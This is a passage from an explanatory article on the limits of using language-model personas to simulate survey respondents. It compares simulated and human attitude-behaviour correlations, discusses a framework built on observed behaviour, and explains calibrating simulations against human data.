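To support a claim about behaviour, the human data must record actions that required some sacrifice, such as time or effort. The tree task meets this condition. Lange and Dewitte found that each additional 40 numbers on a page cut the odds of completing it by 36 per cent, and the longest pages took about four minutes. Choi and colleagues' misinformation surveys do not meet it because they recorded only willingness to share. Self-reported behaviour is not enough either. It tends to agree with attitudes more closely than actual behaviour does, so a simulation could match the link between attitudes and self-reports and still overstate the link between attitudes and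 actual behaviour.

To count as an error in the simulation, the excess correlation should remain after correction for measurement error. It does in the climate study, unless the tree task is close to its minimum possible reliability. The result is less clear in the misinformation surveys. In the American health survey, belief and sharing correlated at 0.61 among people and 0.93 in the simulation. Measurement error would explain the whole difference if both human measures had a reliability of 0.66, which is not unusual for a short questionnaire. In the American climate survey, the correlations were 0.42 and 0.96, and both reliabilities would have to be as low as 0.44 for measurement error to explain the difference.

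Researchers should compare single human answers with single simulated ones. Averaging 13 answers inflated the simulated figures in the misinformation surveys. Li and Ji used one answer per question, but they set the model to give its most likely answer, which varies less than a random draw would.

Drawing GPT-4o-mini's answers at random would probably lower the correlation only modestly. Suchecki and Florès's results imply that differences between repeated runs made up about 16 per cent of the variation in GPT-5-mini's answers. If the share were the same for GPT-4o-mini on the climate questions, the correlation would fall from 0.39 to about 0.33.

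Finally, the simulated figure must lie outside the range that different samples of people would produce. In the Lithuanian survey of employees, some models' errors were smaller than the typical difference between two groups of real employees, so those errors are unremarkable. In the climate data, chance could change a correlation based on nearly 60,000 people by only about 0.01. Lange and Dewitte's three national samples gave correlations between 0.01 and 0.08 for a similar task, so the simulated 0.39 is well above the human range seen so far.

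A link that is too loose is an error under the same conditions. Women's attitudes to taking the pill correlated at 0.57 with whether they took it. If the correlation were near zero in a simulation, a clinic might conclude there was no point in asking women what they thought of the pill. The personas that nearly always robbed the beach they believed was guarded were also wrong about people, because they departed from their beliefs more often than people did.

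### A framework based on observed behaviour

Kutzner and colleagues argue that researchers who want to predict behaviour should test simulations against what people did rather than what they said. They define the "persona intention–behaviour gap" as the difference between what personas say and what the people they represent do. They then compare this gap with the human gap for the same people and behaviour, and call the result the "synthetic intention–behaviour gap".

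One of their examples is an electricity supplier that wants to know whether a new tariff will persuade electric car owners to charge when renewable power is plentiful. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 per cent of personas and 50 per cent of real customers say they would change their charging times, and meters show that 25 per cent of the customers do. The persona gap is 35 percentage points and the human gap is 25, so the personas exaggerate the human gap by 10 points.

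Now suppose that only 25 per cent of personas say they would change. The personas forecast behaviour perfectly but have no gap, while real customers have a gap of 25 points. The supplier would conclude that everyone who wants to change already does, and might drop a reminder scheme that could help customers who want to change but don't. Kutzner and colleagues warn that personas can predict behaviour correctly and still mislead researchers about interventions that work through intentions.

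These examples concern the level gap. Kutzner and colleagues also describe their comparison in terms of coupling, which they don't clearly separate from the level gap. A researcher should report both, since a simulation can match one and miss the other. The framework also pairs what personas say with what real people do, whereas Li and Ji correlated simulated beliefs with simulated actions. The excess they found falls under a separate check of whether the relations between simulated answers match those between human answers.

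How much testing a simulation needs depends on its use:

| Use | What Kutzner and colleagues require for each relevant group of people |
|---|---|
| Exploring ideas or checking question wording | Averages, spread and reactions to wording within the human range |
| Standing in for people in a comparison between groups or conditions | All of the above, plus relations between answers that hold across the groups, realistic effects in known experiments, and some human data for correction |
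| Predicting behaviour or allocating resources | Forecasts of observed behaviour at least as good as simple demographic averages and a model given no persona |

An excessively tight link does not rule out the first use, but it matters more for the others, and an overall average can obscure where it does most harm. A customer without a charger at home may want to change their charging times but be unable to. If personas act on their wishes regardless, the simulation will overstate behaviour change most among people who face such obstacles, and could make a tariff look fairer than it is. Kutzner and colleagues add that it is hard to make models trained to be helpful imitate someone who doesn't know about an option or can't manage the process.

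They also treat relations that are less noisy than the human ones as a failure. That rule is too strict for a researcher who wants to know how attitudes and behaviour are related without measurement error, because a simulation that answered that question perfectly would count as a failure.

Four of the seven authors are founders or employees of Artificial Societies, a London company that sells such simulations, and the company paid for the other three authors' time on the project. The authors declare these ties and say the company as an organisation had no role in setting the criteria. A demanding standard could make the company's products harder to sell, but could also help it win customers' trust if the standard became recognised.

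The framework comes with no new data. It predicts that matching the relations between human answers will do little to improve forecasts of behaviour. If that is right, lowering a simulated correlation from 0.39 to 0.11 would not make the forecasts much better.

### A campaign chosen by simulated belief

Suppose an environmental organisation wants people to plant trees. It tests several messages on personas and chooses the one that most increases belief in climate change. To estimate how many more trees people will plant, it multiplies the change in belief by the difference in planting between personas with stronger and weaker beliefs.

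In the climate experiment, for example, the message that made climate change feel closer to home raised people's belief by 2.3 points. We assume that the simulation predicts this increase exactly, and that its scores for belief and planting have the same spread as the human scores. The table shows how many extra trees the organisation would expect from 100,000 people.

| Source of the correlation | Correlation | Extra trees expected |
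|---|---|---|
| Personas, theory prompt | 0.75 | about 24,000 |
| Personas, plain prompt | 0.39 | about 12,000 |
| Real people | 0.11 | about 3,500 |

In Vlasceanu and colleagues' real experiment, this message appeared to reduce the number of trees people planted. The tighter links make the forecast worse, but even a forecast based on the correct human correlation gets the direction wrong.

The reason is that a correlation compares different people, whereas a campaign tries to change the same people. Its effect has two parts:

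effect on action = (effect on belief × effect of belief on action) + effect through other routes

The correlation is an unreliable measure of how much belief affects action, because people with stronger beliefs differ from others in many ways. In Todorova and colleagues' analysis, for example, people who identified as environmentalists tended to have stronger beliefs and to complete more pages. That identity could produce a correlation even if changing someone's belief did not change what they did.

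The correlation also doesn't measure the other routes, such as the time a long message takes up. If belief affected action as strongly as the human correlation suggests, the message would have added about 0.035 pages per person through belief. Since planting fell, the other routes must have reduced it by more than that.

Asking real people about their intentions might not have prevented the mistake. Frightening messages about climate change increased the share of people willing to post climate information by 12.1 percentage points, more than any other intervention, but appeared to reduce tree planting.

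Asking the model to predict planting directly would add little information. With Li and Ji's theory prompt, when one message raised simulated belief more than another, it nearly always raised simulated action more too, so the prediction about planting would seem to confirm the one about belief. If the organisation wanted only to change beliefs, the link to action would not matter, and it would need to check only the predicted effects on belief.

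### When simulated data can support a causal claim

According to Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, researchers can simply replace people with a model only if the model's errors leave the quantity of interest unchanged. If they want to generalise from tests of the model to new studies, the materials of those studies must also be absent from its training data.

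For a treatment effect, this means the average error must be the same with and without the treatment. If a model predicts one tree too many in both groups, the estimated effect is still correct. If it predicts one tree too many among people who saw the message and half a tree too many among those who did not, the estimated effect is half a tree too high.

A simulation reproduces the link between belief and action accurately only if its errors in predicting action are unrelated to belief. If it predicts too much action from believers and too little from doubters, the link will be too tight, even if those errors cancel out in the average. A simulation can therefore get the link wrong and a treatment effect right, or the reverse.

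Accurate individual answers do not guarantee accurate regression estimates. Hullman and colleagues describe a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90 per cent accurate, but a regression using them was still biased by roughly 30 per cent. Its 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

One cautious use of a simulation is to choose which messages to test on people, but even this requires the simulation to distinguish messages that work from those that don't. Hullman and colleagues cite a study by Cui and colleagues that used models to simulate 156 experiments. The models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects found in people, but also produced significant effects in up to 83 per cent of the cases where people showed none.

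Suppose that 20 of 100 messages work and that both of those rates apply. The simulation would select about 16 messages that work and 66 that don't, so about one in five of its selections would work, no better than choosing at random. Both rates are the highest reported across models, so a given model may do better. Ranking messages may also be more useful than testing whether each effect is significant.

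#### Correcting a simulation with human data

Statistical calibration combines a small human sample with a large simulated one. The model predicts the answers of the people in the human sample, which reveals its errors, and those of many similar people whom nobody has asked. One version, called prediction-powered inference, estimates an average as follows:

estimate = human average − λ × (average prediction for the people in the sample − average prediction for the others)

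The number λ sets the weight given to the predictions. In an invented example, 500 people complete 5.0 pages on average, and the model predicts 6.2 pages for them and 6.3 for 20,000 others. With λ set to 1, the estimate is 5.0 − (6.2 − 6.3), or 5.1 pages. The model's overestimate of 1.2 pages cancels out because it affects both sets of predictions. To estimate a treatment effect, a researcher does this separately for the treated and untreated groups and subtracts one result from the other. Similar methods can correct a regression coefficient, such as one linking attitude to behaviour.

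Calibration removes bias, but it can't add much precision when behaviour is hard to predict. With a very large simulated sample and the best choice of λ, the human sample becomes as informative as a larger one of this size:

equivalent sample = number of people / (1 − share of the variation that the model predicts)

The 19 facts in Todorova and colleagues' analysis predicted 10 per cent of the variation in pages completed. If a model could predict as much, combining its predictions with data from 1,000 people would be as informative as data from about 1,110 people alone. Actual gains have been similar. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones was at most as informative as having 11,275 human decisions.

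The organisation with the tree campaign would need about 3,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a page. Calibration might reduce that only slightly, to about 2,700. Hullman and colleagues point out that a researcher who has enough people to estimate the model's errors well may already have enough to answer the question without the model.

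The method also requires that the human sample come from the population the model simulates, and that the model was not trained on the sample's answers. Where no experiment has tested the intervention itself, Li and Ji suggest calibrating against experiments on similar interventions or running a small human pilot. In either case, the human data must record the behaviour the researcher wants to predict. If the organisation calibrated its forecast against people's promises to plant trees, it would better estimate how many people promise, but it still wouldn't know how many of them plant any.
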